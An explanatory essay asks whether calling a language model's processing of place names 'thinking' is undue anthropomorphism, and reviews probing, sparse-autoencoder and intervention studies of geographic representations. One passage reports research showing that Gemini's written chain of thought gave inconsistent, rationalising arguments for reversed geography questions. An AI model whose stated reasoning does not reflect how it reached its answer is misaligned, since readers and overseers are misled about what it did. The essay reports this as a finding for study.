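# Saying that a language model "thinks": anthropomorphism and the choice of words for what happens inside a model

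## What is being objected to when someone says a model "thinks about" geography?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. People are more likely to anthropomorphize large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, than most other machines, because LLMs produce fluent text, which until recently only people did. Anyone who writes about these models has to decide whether to describe them with verbs normally used for people. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (May 2025), De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero studied what happens inside a language model while it processes place names. They wrote that this might be called "how LLMs think about geographic information", "if such phrasing was not an undue anthropomorphism". They kept the sentence when the paper became a book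 chapter in 2026.

They did not explain what would be undue about it. Although they avoid "think", they use other mental verbs elsewhere in the same chapter, referring to "what LLMs know" and to a mechanism that allows models to "better understand" how the parts of a text affect one another. They also suggest that one experimental result would reveal "some form of geographical awareness". Such language is common, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) remark in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that experts, too, are prone to describing AI systems in the language of intention. Knowing what "think" would describe helps to clarify what the objection to it might be.

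### From "Loughborough" to "market town"

De Sabbata and colleagues use Loughborough, an English town, as an example. Suppose someone types "Loughborough is a" for the model to continue.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". A long place name can break up the same way. The model receives a code for each token, not letters. Each code has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, and these lists enter the first layer of the network.

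A layer takes in numbers and computes new ones, called activations. In the basic step, it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function f. This gives a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where a is the activation, the x's come from the layer below, and the w's are the weights. Training fixes the weights, but activations exist only while the network processes a particular input and differ between inputs. Another mechanism, attention, mixes in activations from earlier tokens, so the word "Lake" after "Loughborough" can turn the computation away from the English town and towards a different place. In their 2025 study of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion weights, De Sabbata and two colleagues recorded 4,096 activations for each token at each layer they examined. When a pattern of activations carries information about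 the input, researchers call it an internal representation.

The last layer yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After "Loughborough is a", the tokens for "market town" should get high probabilities, since Wikipedia describes Loughborough that way in its first paragraph and models train on Wikipedia. Separate software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the model supplies a distribution over possible continuations, while the product's settings determine which continuation a user sees.

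Training sets the network's weights; nobody enters facts about Loughborough by hand. During training, the network processes an enormous amount of text and at each point assigns a probability, p, to the token that comes next. The error is −log p, which is about 1.6 when p is 0.2 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The weights are fixed when training ends, so ordinary conversation does not change them.

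A network at this stage continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, on sample conversations and on human judgements of its answers. Lin stresses that this later training alters the same weights that hold the model's skills, so it is not a polite filter on top of a neutral core. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the process as teaching the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a similar account by Marks and colleagues, in which the early training produces a simulator of many people and fictional figures, and the later training selects and refines one of them. This assistant character has a name and says "I", and it is what most people have in mind when they talk about what ChatGPT thinks.

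### What "undue" can mean

Researchers disagree about whether anthropomorphism is a mistake by definition. Dacey's *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias* distinguishes several senses of the word in research on animals. In the strictest sense, it means the error of crediting animals with human-like traits they lack, which would make "undue anthropomorphism" redundant. In a looser sense, it means any belief that an animal has a characteristically human trait, and such a belief may be true. Dacey prefers to treat anthropomorphism as a way of thinking in which people make sense of other creatures by analogy with themselves, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. Freire and colleagues likewise define it, for AI, as treating a system as if it had human-like understanding or concern "whether or not" its architecture or behaviour warrants this. If anthropomorphism can be correct, the adjective in De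 Sabbata's sentence is needed to mark the unwarranted kind.

The error can also be attributing the wrong mental state, rather than too much intelligence. Dacey's example is a photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee on his way to a space capsule in 1961. Ham appears to be grinning with pride, but in chimpanzees that expression is a fear grin. Viewers who see pride have not overestimated his intelligence, because fear requires no less intelligence than pride does.

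Someone who calls "thinks about geography" undue may be making any of three complaints.

The bluntest objection is that the claim is false because language models do not think about anything. Anyone who says this needs to explain what thinking requires and give a reason to believe that models lack it. Freire and colleagues cite critics who make roughly this objection about knowledge, saying that models "don't know anything" in the human sense.

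A more modest critic says only that the evidence does not establish the claim. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small separate model, to estimate a town's latitude from a language model's activations, and the estimates are good. This shows that the activations contain the information. As Freire and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model uses the information to produce an answer, and showing use would still not be enough to show knowledge or understanding. Better experiments could answer this objection, but they would do little to persuade a critic who thinks the claim is false because thinking requires a body or a life among other speakers.

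The remaining objection is that a sentence can be true in the sense its author intends and still leave readers believing something false. A geographer might write "thinks about" as shorthand for "computes activations that vary with", while a newspaper reader imagines something pondering a map. Freire and colleagues find the same risk in ordinary grammar. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, whatever the writer meant. Researchers would have to study readers, rather than probe activations, to find out whether a phrase misleads them.

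In practice, critics don't keep these complaints separate. Yildirim and Paul proposed the term "instrumental knowledge" for the statistical connections that let a model make useful predictions, to distinguish them from human knowledge. According to Freire and colleagues, critics replied that attributing even a part of human-like knowledge to these systems is "misguided and downright dangerous", because it misleads people about the technology's limits. That reply makes two claims, that the attribution is wrong and that it could harm people, and an argument for one doesn't establish the other. An undue attribution, in the plainest sense, is one that the evidence does not support. That is probably the fairest reading of the sentence by De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, though they might have meant any of the three complaints.

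### What "thinks" can refer to

The verb needs the same treatment, because people use "the model thinks" of at least three different things.

De Sabbata and colleagues were referring to the model's activations. When the model processes "Loughborough, England", thousands of activations take particular values, and the researchers can check whether those values resemble the ones for Market Harborough, another market town in the same county. Users don't see these activations. If this is thinking, it is thinking in the sense of a process that happens before the model produces any words.

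Many products also have the model write intermediate text before its answer, and label that text "thinking". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives a geographical example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asked whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, the model wrote that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the Salar is in Argentina, and correctly answered no. Asked in a separate conversation whether the Salar lies south of the river, it should have answered yes by the same reasoning. Instead it wrote that the two places are on different continents and that "south of" had no meaningful sense between them, and again answered no. In 200 trials of each question, the model correctly answered no to the first 198 times and wrongly answered no to the second 126 times.

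"Thinks" can also refer to the assistant character's apparent opinions. Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026) told readers in San Diego that "ChatGPT thinks we're smarter than all but 18 of the surveyed cities", out of 91. The figures came from *The silicon gaze*, an audit in which Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A typical question named two places, asked which had smarter people or better pizza, and required the model to answer with only one of the two names. The headline's "secretly thinks" therefore refers to a tally of forced choices. OpenAI objected to Axios that forced-choice prompts and older models do not reflect how people normally use ChatGPT or how its current models behave, and Kerche and colleagues concede that the format suppresses ambiguity and nuance.

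How far such a tally reflects a settled opinion can be tested. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) ran a reduced version of the audit on five other models, with 15 countries and six questions, including which country has better vibes and which has the higher life expectancy. They asked each question with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A country's rank differed significantly between at least two of these settings for 77 percent of the combinations of country and question, and for 89 percent on the subjective questions alone. With no task, all five models ranked the countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across the settings, and all five shifted towards the Global South when writing a video script. None of the five was a ChatGPT model, so the experiment does not show that San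 Diego's ranking would change, but it gives a reason to check what task a model was doing when someone reports what it thinks of a place.

Evidence about a model's activations, its written reasoning or its stated opinions is not evidence about the other two. If a probe recovered the latitude of the Ajay River from a model's activations, the same model might still write contradictory arguments about which place is further south. This example is hypothetical and not a finding about Gemini, whose weights Google has not released. Tidy written reasoning does not show that the activations went through the same steps. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether a model's arguments were consistent across reversed questions, and they call passing that test necessary but not sufficient for the text to match the internal computation. When a model states a preference for San Diego over another city by giving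 only the name, its answer does not show how the activations represent San Diego's location. A model could represent the coordinates of every city in California accurately and still give a different answer about their vibes in each new setting.

The subject of the sentence is ambiguous, as well as the verb. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model, meaning a set of weights, from an instance, meaning those weights together with a particular text. Two instances of the same model can give different answers because their conversations differ. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and assigns mental states to the character that emerges in a conversation, which several language models may jointly sustain, rather than to any one network. On that view, "ChatGPT thinks San Diego is relaxed" could be true of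 the character and false of the network.

### Processing and experience

When people think, they handle information, such as by recalling where a town is, comparing two distances or drawing a conclusion. They usually also have a conscious experience of doing so. The word "think" covers both, and speakers seldom need to specify which they mean when talking about people.

Writers on language models need to say whether the words they use imply experience or only function. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have. Freire and colleagues draw on a similar division in psychology, between agency (planning, communicating, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure, consciousness), and note that attributing agency to a system doesn't automatically mean attributing experience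 to it. Grzankowski and colleagues apply the distinction to particular words. They think knowledge, belief and desire can be understood in "metaphysically undemanding" terms, which don't require the system to feel anything, but that consciousness can't, so they advise much greater caution about attributing it.

Most of the dispute over "thinks" concerns how models handle information, rather than whether they are conscious. Grzankowski and colleagues call those who accept at least some mental descriptions of language models inflationists, and those who reject them all deflationists. Their standard example of the disagreement is whether models understand the meanings of words, which Bender and Koller deny and Søgaard affirms. The broadest defence of AI cognition that they cite, by Cappelen and Dever, takes no position on consciousness. Surveys that Freire and colleagues cite also suggest that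 consciousness is not the main point of dispute, though they are old by the standards of the field. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, about 3 percent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the AI systems of the day were conscious, and 82 percent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1 percent chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024.

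Members of the public more readily attribute experience to language models. Freire and colleagues report that many users ascribe some degree of consciousness to them, and that more frequent users ascribe more of it. A researcher can therefore write "thinks" to mean only that a model processes information, be right about the model, and still leave many readers with the impression that it is conscious.

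## What has been found inside models when they process place names?

De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether a language model's activations are more similar for places that are close together. This would match Tobler's first law, a rule of thumb in geography that near things are more closely related than distant ones. The researchers set out to reject the possibility that a model learns facts about towns without regard to where they are, in which case its activations for Loughborough would be no more similar to those for Market Harborough than to those for Palermo.

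### Neighbouring towns in Mistral-7B

The place names came from GeoNames, a free gazetteer: 6,294 in the UK, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in the states of New York, New Jersey, Connecticut and Pennsylvania. Many names are ambiguous; for example, New York State has a Liverpool, and Italy has 77 places called San Lorenzo. So each prompt consisted of the town's name followed by its country within the UK, Italian province or American state.

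The model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, from the French company Mistral. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the activations at layers 7, 15 and 31, counting from zero, to cover an early, a middle and the final stage of the computation. They averaged these over the tokens, which left 4,096 numbers per place at each layer. They call the point in the network that produces one of these numbers a neuron. Each of the 12,288 neurons across the three layers has a value for every town, and these values can be plotted on a map.

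To test whether neighbouring towns have similar values, they used a standard statistic called Moran's I:

I = (N / W) × [Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)] / [Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²]

N is the number of towns, xᵢ is the neuron's value for town i, and x̄ is its average over all the towns. In the simplest version, wᵢⱼ is 1 if towns i and j are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. W is the sum of all the w's, which are unrelated to the network's weights. Two neighbours whose values are both above average or both below have a positive product, which raises I, while a pair with one above and one below lowers it.

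If four towns in a row have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2.5. The deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 5. The products for the three neighbouring pairs are 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 1.25. The formula counts every pair in both directions, so this sum doubles to 2.5 and W is 6. This gives I = (4/6) × (2.5/5), or about 0.33. If the same values are in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, the products are −2.25, −0.75 and −0.25, and I falls to about −0.87.

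To check whether a value like 0.33 could be luck, researchers usually shuffle the values among the towns and see how often the result is at least as high. Four values have 24 possible orders, and only 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse reach 0.33, so p is 2/24, or about 0.08. Four towns are too few to rule out luck. With thousands of towns, random shuffles nearly always give an I close to zero.

De Sabbata and colleagues calculated Moran's I separately for the UK, Italy and the four states. They counted a neuron as spatially patterned if p was below 0.01 and I was at least 0.3 in at least one of those areas. Of the 12,288 neurons, 1,841 (14.98 percent) passed. By chance alone, about 120 would have a p-value below 0.01 in any one area, but hardly any of those would also reach an I of 0.3, so chance doesn't explain why so many neurons responded similarly to neighbouring towns.

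### What the prompts gave away

One possible cause is the prompt itself. The prompt for every place in New York State included the words "New York", and the averaging included the activations on those words. Suppose a neuron responds only to "New York". Four towns in a row, two in New York and two in Pennsylvania, would have the values 1, 1, 0, 0, and I would again be 0.33. With ten towns, five on each side of the border, it would be 0.78. A neuron can therefore pass the threshold even if the model has no information about where the towns are.

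De Sabbata and colleagues expected some similarity of this sort. They said that clusters at a different scale from the areas in the prompts would be more telling, and they found some. One of the most strongly patterned neurons in layer 7 has very high values for New York State and Northern Ireland, which the prompts named. But in Italy its values rise from north to south, although no prompt said which part of the country a province was in. A neuron in layer 15 has high values across East Anglia and the East Midlands and lower ones in London, Birmingham, Liverpool, Manchester, New York City and Philadelphia. However, the paper maps only a handful of examples and doesn't report how many of the 1,841 neurons have patterns that the prompts can't explain, so that total is not a count of neurons that carry geographic information beyond what the prompts supplied.

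The Italian gradient is better evidence than the total. The prompts for Cosenza and Palermo share no word that means "south", so any similarity in their activations must come from training. But the province names alone may produce it. Texts about Calabria and Sicily share a good deal of vocabulary, and a neuron that reflected this overlap would show the same gradient whichever towns came before the province names. The paper doesn't report results for prompts with the province alone or with towns attached to the wrong provinces, which would have separated the town's contribution from the province's.

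### Splitting neurons into features

A neuron that responds to New York State, Northern Ireland and southern Italy is hard to describe in words. Many interpretability researchers suspect that such neurons are normal, because a network has more things to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each thing over several neurons. They call this the superposition hypothesis. Researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these things again.

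De Sabbata and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 15. Its encoder turned the 4,096 numbers for a place into 32,768 numbers, kept at most the 2,048 largest and set the rest to zero. Its decoder then rebuilt the original 4,096 from those that remained. Training adjusted both until the rebuilt numbers came close to the originals. Researchers call the 32,768 numbers features, and they hope that each will come to stand for a single thing because most have to be zero for any one place.

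Some of the features are easier to name than any neuron. One is high for Wales, which the prompts mentioned. Another is very high throughout southern Italy and low in the rest of Italy, the UK and the four states. A third is high in big cities, including New York, Philadelphia, London, Manchester and Milan. A fourth is high around Venice and Liverpool. The researchers considered whether it might represent historic ports, but noted that it is low around Genoa, which has a similar history.

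Only 67 of the 32,768 features, or 0.2 percent, passed the same test for spatial pattern. De Sabbata and colleagues took this as a sign that the model represents geographical information in a "sparse and diffuse manner". But they also report that 99.53 percent of the features were zero for every place name they tried. That leaves about 154 that were ever active, and 67 is 44 percent of those. The two percentages suggest opposite conclusions, and neither measures how much of the model deals with geography. The 0.2 percent depends on the number of features, which the researchers set higher than the 20,343 place names they had to train on, and the 44 percent depends on the input, which contained only places. De Sabbata and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition needs work.

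Another reason for caution about the 67 comes from *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies similar methods to numerical summaries of satellite images and includes a control in which the decoder stays frozen during training. On both sets of summaries, the median Moran's I was 0.22 for the features of a properly trained autoencoder and 0.21 for those of the control. Satellite data are not language, but if the input already varies smoothly across the map, features can inherit that smoothness whether or not training has found anything meaningful. De Sabbata and colleagues had no control of this kind.

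### Reading latitude and longitude

An older line of work had put the question more literally, by trying to get a map of the world out of a model. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave 39,585 place names to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the activations on the last token of each name. Where a name ended in a state or province they moved it to the front, so that "Dallas County, Iowa" became "Iowa's Dallas County" and the last token was not the state. Then they trained a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude by multiplying each activation by a number and adding up the results. In matrix form, with the activations in A and the true coordinates in Y, they looked for the numbers W that minimise

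‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the error. The second penalises large values in W, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The probe was tested on places left out of its training, using R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that its predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average location.

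The largest model, with 70 billion weights, reached 0.91 on places around the world, 0.86 on places in the United States and 0.36 on places within New York City. A more flexible, non-linear probe did little better. The predictions form recognisable continents when plotted on a map.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the main objection, that a model might encode only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training examples and put every town in the middle of the right country. The result would look like a map, but all its geometry would come from the probe. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places in that country. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a town's true location than the town's own predicted position was. Random guessing would give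 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

They also toned down their summary. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who objected that correlations are not causal models, quotes the original abstract in *muddles about models* as saying that language models learn "literal world models". The later version says that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

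Barenholtz (2026) tested this objection in *World Properties without World Models* by repeating the probing with static word vectors. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for one word, computed from the other words that tend to appear near it. The vectors for the words in a place name are averaged, and no network processes the name. Barenholtz also used vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places with the same name, such as one San Lorenzo and another. The table compares both kinds of vector with two language models on the same held-out places. The within-country figures are correlations, where 0 means that the probe cannot tell which of two towns in a country is further north or east.

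| What the probe read | R², latitude / longitude | Ordering within a country, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for Wikipedia entries | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

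Much of what looks like a map is thus already present in which words occur together in text. Western places are associated with the vocabulary of American universities, and eastern ones with British spellings such as "organising". A rule that puts every place at the average position of its country gets an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama 2's results. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probes' training data, every probe did worse on that continent than guessing the average location would have.

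The comparison doesn't show that Llama 2 relies only on word association, though, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does. Llama's typical error is less than a third of the Wikipedia vectors' error, even though the vectors have the advantage that the place each name refers to has already been identified. Pythia matches those vectors on R² with half their error. Barenholtz also removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear model could predict from the country alone, and trained a new probe on the remainder. That probe ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, well above the figures in the table. So the activations contain more local geography than the usual probe picks up, probably because most of that probe's score comes from getting the country right.

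Results like these justify saying that a place's rough location can be read from the activations. The same caution applies to Moran's I, because word vectors for neighbouring towns would very likely be similar too, and De Sabbata and colleagues did not compare their neurons with word vectors.

### Asking the model

Probes don't show whether a model can use the information they find. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model. In August 2025, a blogger gave models latitudes and longitudes a couple of degrees apart, told them to reply only "Land" or "Water", and shaded each point on a map by the probability of each word. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family answered "Land" everywhere, so it produced no map. The seven-billion-weight version produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas and Eurasia should be. The largest models from several companies produced easily recognisable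 continents.

Sceptical readers pointed out that the training text must contain many coordinates, in Wikipedia articles and gazetteers. Memorised coordinates would explain a correct answer about Paris, but they would less easily explain the blobs, since a model that had memorised only towns should produce specks of land around them. A bad map, however, does not clearly show that a model lacks geographical knowledge, since many people who can sketch Africa from memory could not say what lies at 15° north, 12° east.

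Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this difference between recalling and extrapolating. They trained three models on descriptions of neighbourhoods from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, withholding whole districts. When the models received locations as ordinary written coordinates, they did best on locations they had seen in training. In the withheld districts, they did better with a purpose-built numerical code that gives nearby points similar values. Written coordinates lack this property. For example, 33.99 and 34.01 are close together but share few digits, while 34.01 and 84.01 are far apart but differ in only one. Chu and colleagues call success in the withheld districts "geospatial reasoning", which they define as correct prediction in regions that the training data did not cover. This definition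 makes the claim testable, although the phrase sounds like a claim about thought.

Correct answers can also be unstable. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, generated questions about 506 electoral wards in English cities, such as whether Prescot is west of Todmorden, and paired each with its opposite. They counted a model as consistent on a pair only if it got both right. Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy and 25 percent consistency. On yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55 percent for accuracy and 26 percent for consistency. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the model that De Sabbata and colleagues examined, scored 51 and 17 percent.

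So the same model has activations that vary with the location of towns, but its answers about wards are no better than guesses. The two results are compatible, because wards are obscure and the experiments used different places. But they are a good reason to distinguish "the activations carry information about location" from "the model knows where places are", at least if knowing is supposed to show up in answers.

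Radouane and colleagues also trained probes to tell whether a question was about direction, distance, borders or some combination. The probes were right more than 99.9 percent of the time for the Llama and Qwen models, and the researchers concluded that most models "clearly recognize concepts". However, the questions contained words like "north" and "close", so a probe could succeed by detecting a word, much as a neuron in Mistral could appear to represent geography by detecting "New York". The probes generalised to some extent, reaching about 75 percent accuracy on a region they had not seen. For the Mistral models they scored only 53 to 58 percent even on familiar material, which the researchers attribute to the models' limited capacity for abstraction. But a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, and since the answer was written in the question, it seems at least as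 likely that something went wrong with the probe.

### Changing the activations

Researchers need to show that a model's output depends on its information about location before they can say that the model uses that information. Philosophers have reached a similar view. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that almost any structure mirrors almost any other if there is enough freedom in how to match them up. On the accounts that Williams discusses, an internal map represents a territory only if the system exploits the match, so that its success depends on how good the match is.

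Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama-2-7B whose values tracked location. They set these neurons to zero one at a time while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten points where its predictions worsened most. For one neuron, these were mostly in descriptions of climate. For another, many were in sentences about Europe, such as one that describes Mount Etna as among the tallest active volcanoes there. This is evidence that the neurons matter, but it shows only that the model needed them for something. It would be more convincing to change a location inside the model and get the matching change in its answer. They did that for time, shifting the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book, but not for space.

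In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the activations for a city in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, so that a probe would read a different location from them. They then checked which country the model named next. Moving the location away from the truth reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.2 of a percentage point. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its ceiling. The lopsided result would also fit if eighty rounds of changes had damaged the activations in general. In their most direct test, they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, trained to read the country from the model's last layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, as expected if location matters, but its answer was still Japan.

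A much cleaner case comes from a model that has never processed a sentence. Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the same type as GPT-2 on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns, and reconstructed the street map that its outputs implied. The map was tangled, and they concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map". Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the version trained on random walks and found a pattern of activations for nearly every intersection. They then edited the activations so that the taxi's encoded position was next to its destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, the model's next move went straight to the destination on at least one ride. They also found activations that encode the direction of the destination. Setting these to north or south sent the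 taxi that way, and deleting them left its turns legal but made it much less likely to reach distant destinations.

"Uses" is the right verb here, because when the researchers changed the position or the direction, the route changed to match. Beckmann and colleagues could also explain the tangled map. Thousands of intersections share a small set of activations, and late in a long ride the pattern for the true position gets weak enough for another to override it. When the researchers set destinations much further away than those in training, the model made an impossible turn on 8.5 percent of rides, although they could still decode its position 99 percent of the time. A model can therefore give wrong answers even when its internal map is good. This model is much simpler than ChatGPT, though, and deals with only one street grid.

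The evidence from ordinary language models is less clear so far. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes spatial reasoning tasks in which probes could partly recover the relevant positions, with an R² of at most 0.40, and swapping activations reliably shifted the output. It nevertheless concludes that spatial information is "weakly integrated into decision-making". A model's output may change when researchers alter some activations, even if those activations have little influence on it in normal operation. A model can therefore "use" information to a greater or lesser degree, and a successful intervention doesn't show how much it normally does.

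De Sabbata has since used interventions too. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) cite the 2025 work and then state that probes and sparse autoencoders "can only provide preliminary evidence". They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, prompts that placed each of 249 British towns either "near" a city or at a stated distance from one, between five and a thousand miles. Then they reran the distance prompt with some activations copied from the "near" prompt, and measured how far the predicted next words moved towards those for "near". Copying early-layer activations at the last token of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles", had the strongest effect. This shows that the output depends on how the model processes the number. The results are weaker evidence about space, since the effect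 was weaker and more scattered at the words "miles from", and the researchers describe them as preliminary.

### "To be more precise"

The 2025 paper includes none of these interventions, nor does it report putting any questions to Mistral. It found activations that vary with location, in some cases following divisions that the prompts did not mention. Its references to what models "know" and to "geographical awareness" go beyond this evidence. A successful probe would show that the activations encode information about location, but it could not confirm anything more that "awareness" implies, and many readers will take the word to suggest experience.

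They first ask whether the model is "capable of evoking more nuanced geographical information processing", then restate the question "to be more precise" as whether "the training has produced weights that can link the input placenames" to outputs about geographical concepts or areas at other scales. The second version drops the mental language, no longer presents the model as an agent, and names the parts of the system involved. This wording is more technical but no more accurate, because it is about outputs, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment found that place names from the same region produce similar activations, including for some regions that the prompt does not name.

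The follow-up on "near" has the opposite problem. It describes its results as revealing aspects of "how (and whether) LLMs understand geographic prompts". The "whether" leaves understanding in doubt, but the paper doesn't say what result would have counted against understanding.

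## Why do critics hold that "thinks" claims too much?

In a 1976 article, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers used "understand" loosely. A programmer would name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, and people would then assume that the loop understood something. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his remedy, which is to rename the loop G0034 and see whether the programmer can still convince anyone that it "implements some part of understanding".

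### Names that grow back

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples. Some AI programs of the time stored facts as links between labelled items, so IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND) recorded that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 doesn't change how the program works, but IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) no longer looks much like knowledge. Yudkowsky suggests replacing all the names, so that nobody who saw only G1071(G1072, G1073) could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers. The meaning was in the English words, which Yudkowsky writes "don't grow back" if someone deletes them.

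Language models are different because nobody labels their neurons to begin with. The neurons in Mistral-7B have only index numbers. De Sabbata and colleagues plotted one feature's values on a map and described the feature as high throughout southern Italy. Anyone who lost that description could plot the values and write it again. The taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues studied is an even better example. If someone deleted the phrase "direction of the destination" from their paper, another team could set the same activations to different values, watch which way the taxi turned, and arrive at much the same phrase.

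McDermott wrote that the programmer is begging the question "until proven innocent", so a test made after the naming can answer his complaint. But the test must lead people back to the same label. A team that received Mistral's activations for 20,000 towns, with no description attached, would probably arrive at "varies with location", and it is hard to see what in the maps would lead them to "thinks about geography".

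Tests are also less neutral than this suggests, because researchers give them wishful names too. Mitchell lists the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, on which the best programs had outscored people by 2021. Headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, describe how such a score can mislead. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test called the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Other researchers then added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer hinted at the right answer, and BERT's performance fell to chance. BERT is too old to be evidence about current models, but a test's name is still a poor guide to what the test measures.

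A model can also pass a test that defines the word narrowly. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes Phil Agre, who wrote in 1997 that the practical purpose of AI is to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", meaning words such as planning, choosing and reasoning. Researchers give such a word a formal definition and then build something that satisfies it. Chu and colleagues, for example, defined "geospatial reasoning" as correct prediction in districts missing from the training data. Their models can meet that definition, but a reader who knows only the everyday sense will credit them with more. Agre thought that the vagueness made methods seem more widely applicable than they were and kept designers from imagining alternatives, though he did not regard the practice as conscious deception.

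Mitchell considers the defence that such words are only shorthand. David Silver, who led the research on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, said of one match that it was only towards the end that "AlphaGo thought it would win". Mitchell accepts that DeepMind's scientists know AlphaGo has no thoughts in the human sense, but replies that shorthand can mislead the public and can shape how experts see their own systems. The defence is quite good here, because AlphaGo calculates an estimate of its chance of winning, and Silver's sentence can be translated into a statement about that estimate. Mitchell's reply therefore depends on how the words affect people, which the chapter supports with examples but no measurements. "Thinks about geographic information" can't be translated in the same way until someone specifies what it refers to.

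### Amoebae and submarines

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to using human words for machines even where some likeness supported them. In *On anthropomorphism in science*, Dijkstra (1985) describes a film of living amoebae shown at a meeting of the Royal Netherlands Academy. Grey blots drifted about the screen for a long while before one began to divide. Its two halves pulled apart until only a thread connected them. When the thread broke, a hundred scientists sighed with relief, as though two individuals had finally got free of each other.

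Dijkstra argued that any analogy between a person and a thing is "always negligible in comparison to the differences", and that a writer who uses the human word can't control which human connotations come with it. A reader of "thinks about Loughborough" might picture the town or imagine some interest in it. De Sabbata and colleagues presumably want neither, but they can't prevent either if they use that verb.

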